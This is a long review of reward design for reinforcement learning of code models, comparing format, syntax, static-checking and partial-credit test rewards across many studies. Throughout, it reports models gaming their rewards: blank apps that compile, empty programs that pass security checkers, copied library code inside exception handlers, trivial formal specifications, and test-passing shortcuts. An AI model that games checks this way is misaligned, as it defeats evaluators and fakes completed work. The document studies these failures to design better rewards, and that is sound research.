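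*What Broke & Why* reports more negative results from the logs of four training runs with variants of GDPO. None of the runs did better than a baseline with a single gated reward. One diluted the signal for correct answers across five reward terms, another was unstable, and in the last two the model learned nothing. One of those two also ran out of memory, so it is weak evidence about the method. The paper concludes from the logs that the extra terms should be gated on correctness.

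*CorrGRPO* (2026), a later refinement, does not solve this problem either. It accounts for correlations between the reward terms, but when combined with GDPO it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number. This changes the size of the update but not how much syntax counts relative to correctness.

### What makes a term harder to satisfy emptily

A reward term is hard to earn through superficial compliance if the easiest way to earn it is to do part of the task. The check for the `selection` field doesn't meet this standard, because a program can pass it on every input with a constant. Massoudi and colleagues' constraint check is harder to pass this way because the requirements change from one instance to the next. A program generally has to read them to meet them all, except where a trivial selection is allowed.

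Checking a program's behaviour is also safer than checking its text. A designer could test whether a solver uses the interactions by running it twice on the same items, with interactions that call for different selections, and seeing whether its answer changes. Mentioning the interactions in a comment would not be enough to pass. However, the second run takes extra computing time, and a program could still change its answer in response to the interactions without getting any closer to solving the task.

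Some reward terms need a second condition to close a loophole. *DualSQL* (2026) rewards a query for finding all the necessary tables and columns but reduces the credit if it includes unnecessary ones, which would penalise the padded query in the earlier example. *Think2SQL* penalises redundant tags, because a model could otherwise exploit the format reward by repeating them. These corrections leave other shortcuts open. Penalising unnecessary columns, for instance, does not penalise a wrong filter value.

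The most reliable protection is to give partial credit only when the final result is correct. *DualSQL* adds 0.1 for using tools only if the final query is right, so pointless trial queries earn nothing extra unless the model also solves the task. *ReEx-SQL*, by contrast, rewards exploration even when the final query is wrong. Requiring a correct result gives the model no guidance on failed attempts. More generally, as a check comes closer to testing the whole task, fewer weak attempts pass it, and a group of attempts more often has no differences in reward to learn from.

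### From possible shortcuts to observed ones

Training can reinforce a high-scoring empty program only if the model already writes such programs from time to time. If 1% of a model's programs use some shortcut, a group of eight contains at least one of them about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. Larger groups are also more likely to contain rare solutions.

Massoudi and colleagues used groups of 64, and their model did not end up with empty selections. After training, all its remaining failures on the selection problem were timeouts. The empty program's likely negative advantage early in training helps explain this. In a typical early group, with 23 feasible answers, its reward of 0.174 is below the mean as long as the feasible answers have an average quality score of at least 0.1, even if every other program crashes.

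ReEx-SQL's entity term also seems to have done more good than harm. In a comparison that used lower reward weights than the final ones, the model answered 60.9% of BIRD's development questions correctly with all the terms, 57.8% without the entity term, and 59.2% without the exploration term. A term with an obvious loophole can still help if it detects the model's typical mistakes. For example, a model that often picks the wrong table benefits from credit for the right one, even if it could also earn that credit by naming every column.

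Sijwali and Saha do not report how many of their trained models' programs printed a constant, as `print(0)` does, or hid a crash behind an exception handler. Rising rewards would not show how common such programs are, either. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that with more terms in the reward, the total rose mainly because of the easier ones, while the reward for passing tests remained low.

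*BoT-GRPO* (2026) reports a clear case of empty compliance in a model trained to write small web applications. In one experiment, the reward came only from a compiler and a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code. The share of applications that compiled rose to about 74%, but they displayed a blank page. For a crop rotation planner, for example, the model wrote a container, a heading and the start of a form, followed by repeated, meaningless words, and the build tool accepted it. Adding a language model that read the code and judged whether it did the task removed this behaviour.

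## What happens in training when format and syntax are rewarded

The blank web applications in *BoT-GRPO* came from a reward that gave no credit for doing the task. Most designers combine format and syntax terms with credit for correct results. A format or syntax term can then have one of three effects. It may level off harmlessly once nearly every program earns it. It may draw training away from correctness, so that the model solves fewer problems than it would have without the term. Or it may leave the model worse at solving problems than it was before training.

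Researchers cannot tell these outcomes apart from the total reward alone. They need a separate record of each reward term, a comparison run without the term in question, and the model's score before training. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends checking the reward's components first when this happens. Few papers report everything needed, and the pilot by Sijwali and Saha used too few prompts to settle the question.

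### Five rewards for two diffusion models

*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian et al., 2026) compares five rewards on two 7-billion-parameter code models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. Both are diffusion language models, which start with masked tokens and fill them in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Each run trained on problems that models rarely solve, using a GRPO-style method with ten programs per problem.

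The table gives the scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of competition problems.

| Reward | What earns credit | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | DiffuCoder: LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | Dream-Coder: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-based | Share of tests passed | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | The reply contains code that a script can extract | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
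| Syntax | The code parses | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static checking | Score from Pylint | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | Resemblance to a reference solution | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

Pylint checks Python code without running it and deducts points for undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style. Ouyang and colleagues divide the Pylint score by ten and give this credit only to code that parses.

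For DiffuCoder, static checking gave the best result on both benchmarks, and syntax credit alone gave the worst. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that syntax credit encourages programs that are valid but wrong. For Dream-Coder on LiveCodeBench, however, syntax credit gave twice the score of the test-based reward, while static checking barely improved on it.

The test-based reward probably failed because programs so rarely passed the tests. DiffuCoder's test reward stayed near zero throughout training on these problems. Ouyang and colleagues also tried revealing part of the reference solution during training, which makes success easier. With a random quarter of the solution's tokens revealed, DiffuCoder trained on the test-based reward scored 68.1 on HumanEval and 16.3 on LiveCodeBench, better than with static checking and no hints. But with half revealed, it scored only 54.5 on HumanEval, so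 the results are erratic.

Each reward had only one run, with a single random seed. The test-trained DiffuCoder's HumanEval score of 53.9% also doesn't fit the stated measure. Ouyang and colleagues state that a problem counts as solved only if all three sampled programs pass every test. With 164 problems, such a score could be 53.7% or 54.3%, but not 53.9%. The HumanEval scores all fit the share of 492 individual programs (three per problem) that passed. If that is what they are, the format-trained DiffuCoder wrote 321 correct programs and the test-trained one 265.

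### Why a format reward can raise a test score

DiffuCoder scored 11.3 points higher on HumanEval with a format reward than with a test-based reward, even though a format reward teaches no programming. One possible reason is that an evaluator can't run code it can't extract. When all three samples must pass, small formatting problems add up. If a model always solves a problem but the evaluator can extract code from only 95% of its replies, all three samples pass about 86% of the time, assuming independent failures. Learning the format would then add about 14 points without improving the code.

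*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) gives an extreme example from text-to-SQL. One trained model scored 0.0% because 1,030 of its 1,034 replies surrounded the query with prose, and the evaluator accepted only a query by itself. None of the first 400 training rollouts did this, but 391 of the last 400 did. The reward came from a model that judged quality and did not penalise the extra prose.

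*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) separates improvement in formatting from improvement in solving mathematics problems. After training with a privacy-protecting version of GRPO, the model's accuracy rose by about 2.5 points under a scorer that required the answer in a box, but by only 1.25 under one that also accepted unboxed answers. The gain came entirely from problems where the original model had not boxed its answer, and accuracy on the rest fell slightly.

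A second possible explanation for DiffuCoder's score is that the format reward hardly changed the model. The reward quickly rose to nearly 1, so in most groups every sample would have received the same reward, leaving no difference to learn from. Meanwhile, noisy updates from rare test successes may have made the test-trained model worse than the original.

The original model's score would help decide between these explanations, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report it for either model. When their abstract describes static checking as improving DiffuCoder from 53.9 to 67.1, the 53.9 is the score after training on tests, not the original model's score. The table therefore can't show whether any of the five rewards improved the original model.

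Even a real improvement might have little to do with what the reward measures. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether the cause was the training method, benchmark problems in the model's earlier training data, or the model's existing strength.

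### Mixing the easy terms with tests

Ouyang and colleagues also combined the test-based reward with the other four terms.

| Terms added to the test reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | DiffuCoder: LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | Dream-Coder: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 48.0 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 8.7 |
| Format, syntax | 53.0 | 10.7 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
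| Format, syntax, similarity | 49.6 | 8.4 | 70.9 | 9.3 |
| Format, syntax, static checking | 54.1 | 10.8 | 70.3 | 3.9 |
| All four | 53.9 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 11.1 |

Every reward mixture lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score by at least four points but raised Dream-Coder's, although the increase was tiny for the mixture with static checking and no similarity term.

An appendix to the paper tracks each reward term during training. The format and syntax terms rise quickly and level off, while the test term stays low and noisy. Ouyang and colleagues warn of reward dominance, in which a model raises its total reward through the easy terms without writing more correct programs.

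The curves alone don't show that the easy terms held the test term back, because the test term was just as flat when it was the only one. The fall in DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench scores is better evidence of crowding out, but the scores don't fully fit that explanation. If the format term had dominated training, the mixture of format and tests should have performed like format alone, which scored 14.0. Instead, the mixture scored 8.9, well below either reward by itself. The mixture also scored lowest on HumanEval, at 48.0, compared with 65.2 for format alone and 53.9 for tests alone. Chance differences between runs could explain these results, and so could some interaction between the terms.

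The effect also depended on the training problems. Among the rewards used to train DiffuCoder on medium-difficulty problems, a mixed reward gave the best LiveCodeBench score, 16.2. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that extra terms can interfere when the test reward is already informative and help when it is not. DiffuCoder is an awkward example of interference with an informative reward, because the mixtures did worst on hard problems, where its test reward stayed near zero.

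### Training on format alone

Rewarding a model only for format can destroy a skill it already has. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer inside answer tags, but the reward depended only on the tags. A script measured accuracy separately by taking the last number in each reply as the answer.

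| Training step | Replies in the right format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.438 | 0.228 |
| 20 | 0.968 | 0.060 |
| 40 | 0.998 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.025 |

The evaluation used 50 problems, and the figures are consistent with eight replies to each, which would mean that correct answers fell from 91 to 10 out of 400. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, while the model was still learning the format. Once nearly every reply had the tags, most groups were degenerate, so the reward could do little further harm but also could not restore the lost skill.

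The script's method of finding answers probably does not explain the collapse. In a separate check of 500 replies, the script was right about 96% of the time when it reported a number, and it found 91% of the answers that a larger language model identified. However, that check did not cover replies from the model after training on format. The model may have stopped reasoning in those replies, since a short guess inside the tags received the same reward as a careful solution, but the published results contain no examples that would confirm this.

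This single run of a very small model shows that learning a format can reduce accuracy when nothing in the reward depends on correct answers. It can't show that a format term does the same when the reward also includes accuracy, and the researcher's other runs suggest that it doesn't. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, correct answers rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and correct format from 0.390 to 0.838. When only accuracy was rewarded, correct answers rose slightly more, to 0.335, while correct format fell to 0.062. The accuracy reward in both runs gave credit if the right number appeared anywhere in the reply, whether or not the reply used the tags.

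Training on format alone does not always cause a collapse. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), which also concerns mathematics, for about the first 15 steps a format-only reward worked as well as a reward for correct answers. Performance then levelled off and had barely improved after 100 steps. The paper attributes about 85% of the early gain to learning the format. This outcome is harmless, but it means a short training run can make a format reward look as good as a reward for correct answers.

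A format term can also help when each step of a task depends on correct formatting. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes agents that call software tools, where a badly formed call is an invalid action. With credit for correct format at each step, errors fell quickly and attempts took about 27% less time. Without that credit, more than 20% of calls were still malformed after 50 updates, and the share of completed tasks levelled off below 40%.

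The effect of a format reward also depends on the exact rule. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that adding simple format credit to the reward often works best for mathematics. One stricter rule, meant to stop the model from continuing with gibberish, required fewer than 70 characters after the final answer. Training with this rule collapsed early, and accuracy dropped substantially.

### Static checkers and empty programs

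Static checking worked well as the only reward for DiffuCoder, but in other research it led a model to write programs that do nothing. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave code a reward of 1 if a detector found no security or maintenance problems, and 0 otherwise. In early experiments with this reward alone, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which scored 1 because they had no security flaws.

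*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of work on code quality, describes similar results. In PurpCode, a project on secure code, models learned to write no code because the reward always counted that as secure. Skopin and Kotelnikov found that penalties from static analysis alone pushed small models towards shorter replies.

Ouyang and colleagues' Pylint reward has a similar weakness. Pylint finds no fault in a program with a line of documentation followed by `print(0)`, whatever problem the program was meant to solve. DiffuCoder can't have settled on such programs, since it still solved about two thirds of HumanEval. One difference is that Pylint's usual score depends on the number of faults per statement, so deleting code doesn't automatically raise it. Pylint also catches some real bugs that a parser accepts, such as the misspelt variable `num` in the earlier task of printing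 the largest number. The training was also short, a single pass through the data, and a penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from a reference copy. With more training on the same reward, the model might have settled on such programs.

Yao and colleagues addressed the problem by combining the detector with the share of unit tests passed:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{tests}}.$$

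Code that does not run gets −1 instead. If the two parts have equal weight, an empty program that passes no tests still earns 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but has a security flaw. Secure code that passes every test earns 1, so the model scores higher than it would with an empty program whenever it can write such code. When it can't, an empty program is still safer than an attempt that might crash.

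Their trained models nevertheless improved on both measures. On SafeSQL, a set of database tasks where careless code lets attackers insert their own commands, they beat the other methods compared on both security and correct function at all three model sizes. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025), a model trained with a quality term in its reward solved problems at least as well as one trained without it, and human experts preferred its code in blind comparisons. The quality measure is broader than a syntax check, so this is only indirect evidence about syntax credit.

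### Shortcuts past a verifier

A program can also pass a demanding check without doing the intended work. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast graphics-processor code to replace code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch version, sometimes inside an exception handler. Since the model couldn't write correct replacements, these copies were probably the only rollouts with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation reinforced the copying. The researchers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, but on some tasks it still left the most important operations in PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any reply that used PyTorch's built-in operations.

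In formal verification, a computer proves that a program meets a written specification. This rules out many programs that would pass tests by luck, but a weak specification is easy to meet. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Their first reward gave credit for valid syntax and for specifications the verifier could prove. Fine-tuning had already taught even their smallest model to write valid code more than 80% of the time, so the syntax term had limited room to help.

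As training continued, more specifications passed the verifier, but fewer were at least as strong as the reference. The model left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones instead. It got worse at something it could already do, and the verification term is a more likely cause than the syntax term. When Yan and colleagues added credit for matching or exceeding the reference's strength, the decline stopped, though a slightly smaller share of specifications passed.

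*SpecRL* (2026) guards against the same shortcut by giving zero reward to trivial postconditions such as `ensures true`, which holds for every program. Without that rule, a trivial specification could score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs from given specifications. A program earned 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled without errors, and 0 otherwise. Changing the specification or switching off the verifier also earned 0. During training, a 7-billion-parameter model's average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

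Tan then examined the replies to five of these problems. The programs had become short and repetitive, and some solved the formal problem without solving the intended one. In one case, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model always returned 0. That program earned the full reward because the specification was weak, not because of the 0.1 credit for building. Tan also saw the model settle on templates that built but did not pass verification, which the 0.1 credit would encourage. Five problems are too few to show how common these behaviors were.

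After Tan removed tasks with weak specifications, the average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The thesis's abstract gives this last figure as a verified pass rate of 9.7%, but the average includes the credit for building. The average would be the same if 9.7% of programs passed and no others built, or if 97% built and none passed. The pass rate still fell, because an average of 0.247 requires at least 16% of programs to pass, while at 0.097 at most 9.7% could have passed.

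A later experiment logged building and verification separately. It used a 30-billion-parameter model that could revise its program up to three times after seeing the verifier's errors. Programs that built but failed verification still earned 0.1, and badly formatted replies lost 0.1. Formatting errors declined, more programs built, and the share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The larger model and the extra attempts may explain the better result, but the credit for building did not stop the model from learning to write programs that pass.

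## Whether credit for some passed tests leads to programs that pass them all

A program that passes some tests has produced the right output for some inputs, while code that only builds can still be useless. The pass rate is therefore the partial credit closest to the goal, and the fairest way to test whether denser rewards help. If models gain nothing from it, weaker signals such as syntax credit are harder to justify.

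### A comparison that changed only the reward

Li and colleagues trained three models with each reward and kept all other settings the same. Two, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, reason at length before answering, while the third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, does not. The training set had 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, which collects problems from a site for practising for job interviews. The test set had 403 newer problems from the same sources. The table shows the scores as percentages.

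| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On the first model, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in GRPO training, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was weaker with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies partial credit while full solutions are rare.

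Pass@16 was lower with the pass-rate reward in all four comparisons, even where pass@1 was about the same. In those cases the model succeeded about as often as with the binary reward, but on fewer different problems. The differences are only seven to nine problems out of 403. For the first model under GRPO, 15 test problems were solved only after binary training and eight only after pass-rate training. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five. The four comparisons share the same test problems, so they aren't independent. Together they are good evidence that the pass-rate reward did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

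The two GRPO runs of the first model also solved nearly the same training problems. Both solved 2,650, neither solved 774, and each run alone solved about half of the other 97. Some of this 97% agreement comes from starting with the same model. The 774 problems that neither run solved are more informative, because a denser reward is supposed to help with such problems.

### Weighting the tests and switching rewards

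Li and colleagues tried two ways to improve the pass-rate reward on their first model. One gives harder tests more weight, an idea from *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a reasoning model. *MiMo* follows the International Olympiad in Informatics, which splits a problem into subtasks of different difficulty. Under its strict scheme, a program gets the points for a group of tests only if it passes every test in that group and in all the easier groups. Its soft scheme divides each group's points equally among its tests and awards them for each test passed.

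Li and colleagues could only approximate this method, because Xiaomi has not published all the details. They estimated each test's difficulty from how often three existing models passed it, then sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard. The model trained this way scored 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, no better than the model trained with the plain pass rate as its reward.

The other method uses the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. This should keep the faster start and avoid the later drawbacks. It gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same results as using the binary reward throughout.

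A similar switch made a very large difference in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The paper adapts Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. The model writes the factory in a small language that the researchers invented, so it can't have seen solutions before. On one family of these puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed all 128 attempts at every problem.

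The model learned nothing with a binary reward. With the pass rate alone as the reward, it improved for about 100 updates and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. When the researchers switched to the binary reward after a warm-up on the pass rate, that share stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The warm-up didn't have to teach the model much. Each update used 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 problems. If 0.01% of them were correct, the model would find a solution that a binary reward could reinforce about once every 13 updates. The puzzles in a family also share a strategy, so a solution to one can help with the rest. Li and colleagues' problems have much less in common, and their models could already solve many of them.

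Warm-up did not work on a harder family of puzzles, where the pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed every test. This is possibly because a puzzle with only two answers is easy to satisfy superficially, since a factory that accepts every robot passes every test whose answer is "accept". Training on a related but easier family of puzzles, instead of warming up on the pass rate, also led to near-complete success, but training on an unrelated family of similar difficulty did not.

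### How a worse program can pass more tests

Among the groups where rewards differed at all, 77.5% had at least three different values, so a lack of detail does not explain why the pass-rate reward failed. Li and colleagues looked instead at the direction of the updates.

They took an early version of the model from a pass-rate run and chose 392 problems for which none of the 16 sampled programs was correct. For each problem they had a correct solution $y^*$ from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They applied one small update based on the group and measured how it changed the log-probability of that solution:

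$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^* \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^* \mid x).$$

For most problems, the change was close to zero. The researchers then examined 20 groups one program at a time. In many groups, some programs pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away, so the effects largely cancelled out.

Adding a rewritten copy of the correct solution to the group clearly raised the original solution's probability under both rewards. This comparison favors full solutions, because the added program is a version of the one whose probability was measured. The test can also miss progress, since a model might become more likely to write a different correct program without becoming more likely to write this one.

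One of their problems shows how the pass rate can mislead. The input is a grid of numbers, and the program must replace each number with the remainder when the product of all the others is divided by 12,345. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the answers are 24, 12, 8 and 6. A tempting shortcut is to multiply all the numbers together and divide the product by each number in turn. This works on small grids, but on large ones the product has so many digits that the program runs out of time. A sampled program that took this shortcut passed 84% of the tests.

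An efficient solution takes remainders at every step to keep the numbers small. Ordinary division doesn't work on remainders, so the program multiplies the product of everything before a position by the product of everything after it. A program that does this but starts the second product one position too early gets almost every answer wrong, although a small correction would fix it. In a group that passes half the tests on average, the shortcut would get a positive advantage and the nearly correct program a negative one.

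To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct solution. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the solution and a small change might fix it, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow, or relied on rules of thumb that happened to suit the tests. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 36.5% of those, the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. The figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% when they changed the instructions or used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

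The pass rate ranks the best programs wrongly about a third of the time. The helpful program does at least as well in the other two thirds or so, which makes the pass rate an unreliable guide but still a useful one.

Li and colleagues also report that 57.4% of the groups had a harmful program with a positive advantage and a helpful one with a negative advantage. This figure is less convincing because a group counts if it has just one such pair among its 16 programs. The share was also lower, between 21.5% and 41.9%, with every other combination of judge and instructions.

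### Nine easy tests and one hard one

Wang and colleagues agree in *Beyond Binary* that the raw pass rate is a poor reward, but they attribute the problem to the mix of tests. They sampled programs from Qwen3-8B for problems in TACO, a collection of programming-competition tasks, and counted a test as easy if over 80% of the sampled programs passed it. Before any training, more than 90% of the tests were easy for 53% of the problems.

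Their analysis covers any reward that adds up credit for individual tests:

$$r(y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(y).$$

Here $s_k(y)$ is the same pass-or-fail result as in the formula for the pass rate, and $w_k$ is the weight of test $k$. The plain pass rate gives every test the same weight. If $\rho_k$ is the share of the group's programs that pass test $k$, the group's average reward is $\sum_k w_k \rho_k$. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a program is

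$$A(y) = \sum_k w_k\,\big(s_k(y) - \rho_k\big).$$

A test that every program passes adds nothing to any program's advantage. If 90% of programs pass a test, passing it adds a tenth of the test's weight to a program's advantage, and failing it subtracts nine tenths. One easy test therefore adds little to the advantage of a program that passes it, but many easy tests together can outweigh the only hard test. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias.

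Their method, VeRPO, corrects for the number of similar tests. It uses the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-2\rho_k}}{\hat N(\rho_k)}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_k) = \sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho_k-\rho_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The top of the fraction gives harder tests more weight. The bottom is roughly the number of tests that are about as hard as test $k$, and $\sigma$ sets how similar they have to be. Nine equally easy tests therefore share the weight that one would have had on its own.

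Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one, and the group has ten programs. Eight of them pass all the easy tests and fail the hard one. The ninth passes the hard test and four easy ones, and the tenth passes the hard test and the other five easy ones. Each easy test then has a pass rate of 0.9, and the hard test has a pass rate of 0.2.

The table gives the advantages under four weightings, not divided by the standard deviation. The second weighting counts the hard test three times as much as an easy one, a ratio *CodeLift* (2026) uses in its adaptation of Li and colleagues' difficulty labels. The third weighting uses only the numerator of VeRPO's fraction.

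| Program | Plain pass rate | Hard test counts triple | Difficulty weight only | With density correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first eight | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.12 |
| Ninth | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.46 |
| Tenth | −0.23 | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.48 |

Only the density correction clearly favours both programs that pass the hard test. Tripling the weight of that test is not enough, because the ninth and tenth programs lose more by failing easy tests than they gain by passing the hard one.

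Whether the density correction favors better programs depends on what the programs do. In the earlier task of printing the largest number, suppose that each easy input contains a positive number and the hard input is `-2 -5 -2`. The first eight programs could all print `max([0] + nums)`, which fails only on the hard input. The ninth could print the last number and the tenth the first, and both would be right on the hard input by luck. The correction would then discourage the eight programs that are a few characters from correct and encourage the two that never compare the numbers.

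The correction should work better when the hard tests are large inputs that only an efficient program can handle. It would then count against shortcuts such as the one that divides an enormous product. But a nearly correct program that fails every test earns zero under any weighting.

### What the density correction adds

VeRPO combines this partial credit with a binary reward for passing every test. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems, with ten rollouts per problem. The model had a single attempt in one setting and up to four in the other, where it saw the test results after each attempt. The table shows pass@1 in the second setting on problems from the competition site Codeforces and on LiveCodeBench.

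| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, ordinary GRPO | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Pass rate alone | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Difficulty weights alone | 35.2 | 30.3 |
| Density-corrected credit alone | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| VeRPO's binary part alone | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Binary part and pass rate | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| Binary part and difficulty weights | 35.1 | 30.6 |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4 | 33.1 |

With the ordinary binary reward, 60% to 70% of groups were degenerate during training. With VeRPO, the share was below 25% for most of the run. Using the raw pass rate as the reward also reduced the share substantially, but the model scored lower on both benchmarks than with the binary reward. Reducing the share of degenerate groups therefore doesn't by itself make a reward better.

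Partial credit accounts for only part of VeRPO's 8.8-point lead on Codeforces. VeRPO's binary part alone gained 3.1 points over ordinary GRPO. It does not divide by the standard deviation, and it multiplies the reward for success by 0.95 for every attempt used, so solutions that take fewer attempts earn more. Adding the raw pass rate gained another 1.1 points, and replacing the pass rate with density-corrected credit added 4.7 more. The discount for extra attempts can also give different rewards to programs in a group where all of them eventually succeed, which may explain some of the fall in degenerate groups.

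Codeforces also had the largest gain. Across six benchmarks, VeRPO beat the binary reward by an average of 3.12 points with several attempts and 1.26 with one. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained an average of 3.53 points across four benchmarks. The correction takes less than 0.02% of the training time.

### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies found that the raw pass rate does not reliably beat a binary reward. They reweighted the tests in different ways, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether reweighting helps. Li and colleagues fixed the weights before training and did not correct for the number of similar tests. The closest equivalent in Wang and colleagues' experiments is difficulty weighting without the density correction. Combined with the binary part, this did slightly worse than the raw pass rate on both benchmarks in the table, which fits Li and colleagues'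 result. The main thing Li and colleagues did not test is the density correction.

The number of attempts may explain some of the remaining difference. Li and colleagues' models had one attempt per rollout. In the setting where VeRPO did best, each attempt gets its own partial credit, so a second attempt that passes more tests than the first can earn a higher reward even if the model never solves the problem. A binary reward would give both failed attempts the same score. With a single attempt, VeRPO's average gain of 1.26 points is smaller than some of the gaps in Li and colleagues' results, and neither study shows how much scores vary between repeated runs.

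### Other training runs

*RefineRL* reports a larger benefit from partial credit. Its experiment compared three rewards on a newer version of Qwen3-4B, using the same training data. The linear reward is the fraction of tests passed before the first failure. The squared reward, which is used in the paper's final recipe, is the square of that fraction.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
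|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| Binary | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Linear | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Squared | 70.4 | 61.6 |

Squaring halves the credit for a program that fails halfway through the tests but reduces it by only a tenth for one that fails after passing 90% of them. This makes the reward a compromise between the pass rate and the binary reward. But the reward depends on the order of the tests, so a shortcut that fails only on large inputs at the end of the list would still receive a high reward.

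The binary reward hardly improved the model in this experiment, so the partial rewards were compared with a weak baseline. Nearly half of the training prompts also asked the model to reconsider an earlier solution, with either feedback from the tests or a request to check it again. The paper notes that success was rare on some of these prompts, and partial credit is most likely to help when success is rare. *RefineRL* and VeRPO's stronger setting both train a model to revise its work, but Li and colleagues' experiments do not.

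Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, also found that rewarding the pass rate worked better. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench with that reward and 59.2% with an all-or-nothing reward. Both runs lasted only 100 updates, so the result could be the same early lead that disappeared in Li and colleagues' longer runs. Su and colleagues also cite the higher average reward during training, but this is weak evidence because a program's pass rate can never be lower than its all-or-nothing reward. The average would be higher even if the programs were identical.

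*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found no lasting benefit from partial credit for a 32-billion-parameter model. One of its rewards depends on the size of the smallest input on which a program fails, so a program that fails only on very large inputs gets a higher reward than one that fails on small ones. Another depends on how much of the test suite a program passes. The paper reports that partial credit left the model at about the same balance between correctness and efficiency as a binary reward did. It argues that partial credit only rescales the same test results and gives the model no information about why a program failed.

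In software repair, the imbalance between easy and hard tests can be even greater. A repository's test suite includes many tests that pass before the repair and only a few that fail because of the bug. An empty patch still passes the many, so it would earn a high plain pass rate without fixing anything. *CodeLift* calculates a pass rate for each kind of test and then combines the two. It also uses two other partial rewards as baselines, one adapted from Li and colleagues' difficulty weights and one with the same structure and main settings as VeRPO.

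### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would use VeRPO's density-corrected credit in Li and colleagues' setup, keeping the same models, problems and 768 updates, with one attempt per rollout. It would compare at least four rewards: binary, raw pass rate, binary plus raw pass rate, and binary plus density-corrected credit. All of them should treat the standard deviation the same way, because that choice alone can change the result. Several runs per reward would show whether gaps of one or two points are more than chance.

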